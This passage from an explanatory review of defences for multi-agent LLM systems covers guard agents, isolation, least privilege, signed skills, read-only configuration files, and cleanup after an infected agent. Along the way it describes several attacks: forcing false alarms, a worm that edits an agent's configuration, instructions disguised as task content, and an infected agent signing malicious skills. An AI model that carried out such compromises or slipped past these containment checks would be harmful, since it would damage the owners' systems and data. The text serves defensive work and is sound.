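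The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response to it. Asking the sender to confirm a request causes a short delay, whereas replacing a harmless agent could destroy its memory and unfinished work. An attacker might even trigger false alarms deliberately so that the guard removes harmless agents.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

Isolation can limit the damage even if nobody knows which agent is malicious. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on keeping an agent's inputs, tools, actions and messages separate. It argues that the system itself should enforce these boundaries, because an instruction in a prompt can fail.

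The simplest way to contain an agent is to give it its own machine, or at least its own user account without administrator rights, which closes the route through a shared account. *RecreationWorld* (2026), a set of test environments for computer-using agents, gives each agent a restricted account, shows it only approved copies of files and also limits its network access. Software checks these limits from the agent's own account before a run starts, and a failed check invalidates the run. Such a check might have caught the open internet connection in Anthropic's misconfigured evaluation.

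Such measures help but leave gaps. *BenchShield* (2026) tested six of them separately in sandboxes for evaluating agents, and some kinds of weakness remained no matter which one was used.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its job requires. The shop's reviewer, for example, could read code but not change or run it. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) examines how the service that receives a request decides whether to allow it, after an agent has chosen to make it. An attacker who takes over the reviewer might get it to request a file's deletion, but the file server would refuse. In a team, the reviewer could still ask an agent that has permission to delete the file, which is the confused deputy problem again.

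Signing skills protects against tampering, because the agent's software can refuse to install a version that has changed since its publisher signed it. As with agent cards, a signature doesn't show that the contents are trustworthy, so somebody still has to review them. An infected coding agent with access to the publisher's key could also sign malicious skills.

Read-only configuration files would block the edit that AgentWorm depends on, even if the model tried to make it. The protection has to cover every tool the agent can use, not only the shell. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) treats changes to configuration files as one of the most critical sandbox failures, since they can lead to a takeover of the whole computer. The agent needs somewhere else to save what it learns if these files are read-only, as it does with the sandbox that stopped AgentWorm.

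Treating messages as data is the hardest of these measures to enforce. LLM Tagging only labels a message and relies on the model to heed the label. A stricter approach is to have a model without tool access read the untrusted text and pass on only the facts the job requires. When the courier's agent sends a delivery quote, that model could extract the price and date and send only those two values to the orchestrator. A field that accepts only a number keeps out injected instructions, but the courier's agent could still send a false price.

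This works for quotes but not for open-ended work, where one agent has to explain a problem to another in words. An and colleagues propose a looser version, ACI-Sentinel, which is meant to preserve the information relevant to the task instead of identifying suspicious messages. A model must still judge what is relevant, so an attacker could try to disguise an instruction as part of the task.

### What researchers have tested

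Researchers have tested isolation mostly on individual agents and their tools. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviews several designs, including IsolateGPT, which lets third-party components interact only through fixed interfaces that require permission. IsolateGPT protected against compromised apps and data theft, and added less than 30% overhead to most of the queries tested. Another design groups an agent's actions so that software can undo them. In its developers' own evaluation, it intercepted every high-risk command, and every attempt to undo actions succeeded. However, undoing changes to a computer can't recall a sent email or a stolen password.

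There is less evidence on teams of agents. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), most current defences either confine the agent or check the skills and tools it installs, while fewer address identity and privilege. Jing and colleagues found that research on isolating agents from each other and recovering from attacks was less systematic than research on attacks through users or outside content.

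Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems. Of the 44 works that mainly evaluated security, 42 tested an attack or another failure, but only 16 of those also tested a defence. All but two of the 44 used a fixed set of agents, so there is little evidence about open systems where new agents can join at any time.

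Yang and colleagues also warn that blocking one step of an attack doesn't make the whole system safe if another route leads to the same harm. For example, a filter on the shop's direct messages wouldn't stop an instruction saved in the shared memory, and testing the filter alone wouldn't reveal this gap.

### Cleaning up after an attack

Stopping an infected agent doesn't undo what it has already done. If the shop shuts down the coder, the coder's false notes may still be in the shared memory and its harmful code on the live server. The tester may have copied some of those notes into its own files, and the attacker may have stolen passwords.

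To recover, the owner has to find everything the infected agent wrote and everything other agents derived from it, repair or delete all of that material, and cancel any permissions the infected agent passed on. Yang and colleagues add that the owner must then verify that the system is safe again. They found that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention and containment.

This is practical only if the system records which file or message led to which later action. Ordinary logs may list all the events without showing how they are connected. Yang and colleagues found that only one of the 20 evaluations that examined complete records of a run explicitly mapped these connections.

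Without such a map, the shop could restore every agent and file from a backup. This is simpler, but the shop would lose all legitimate work done since the backup. It would also have to know when the infection began, because a backup made after that would bring the infection back.
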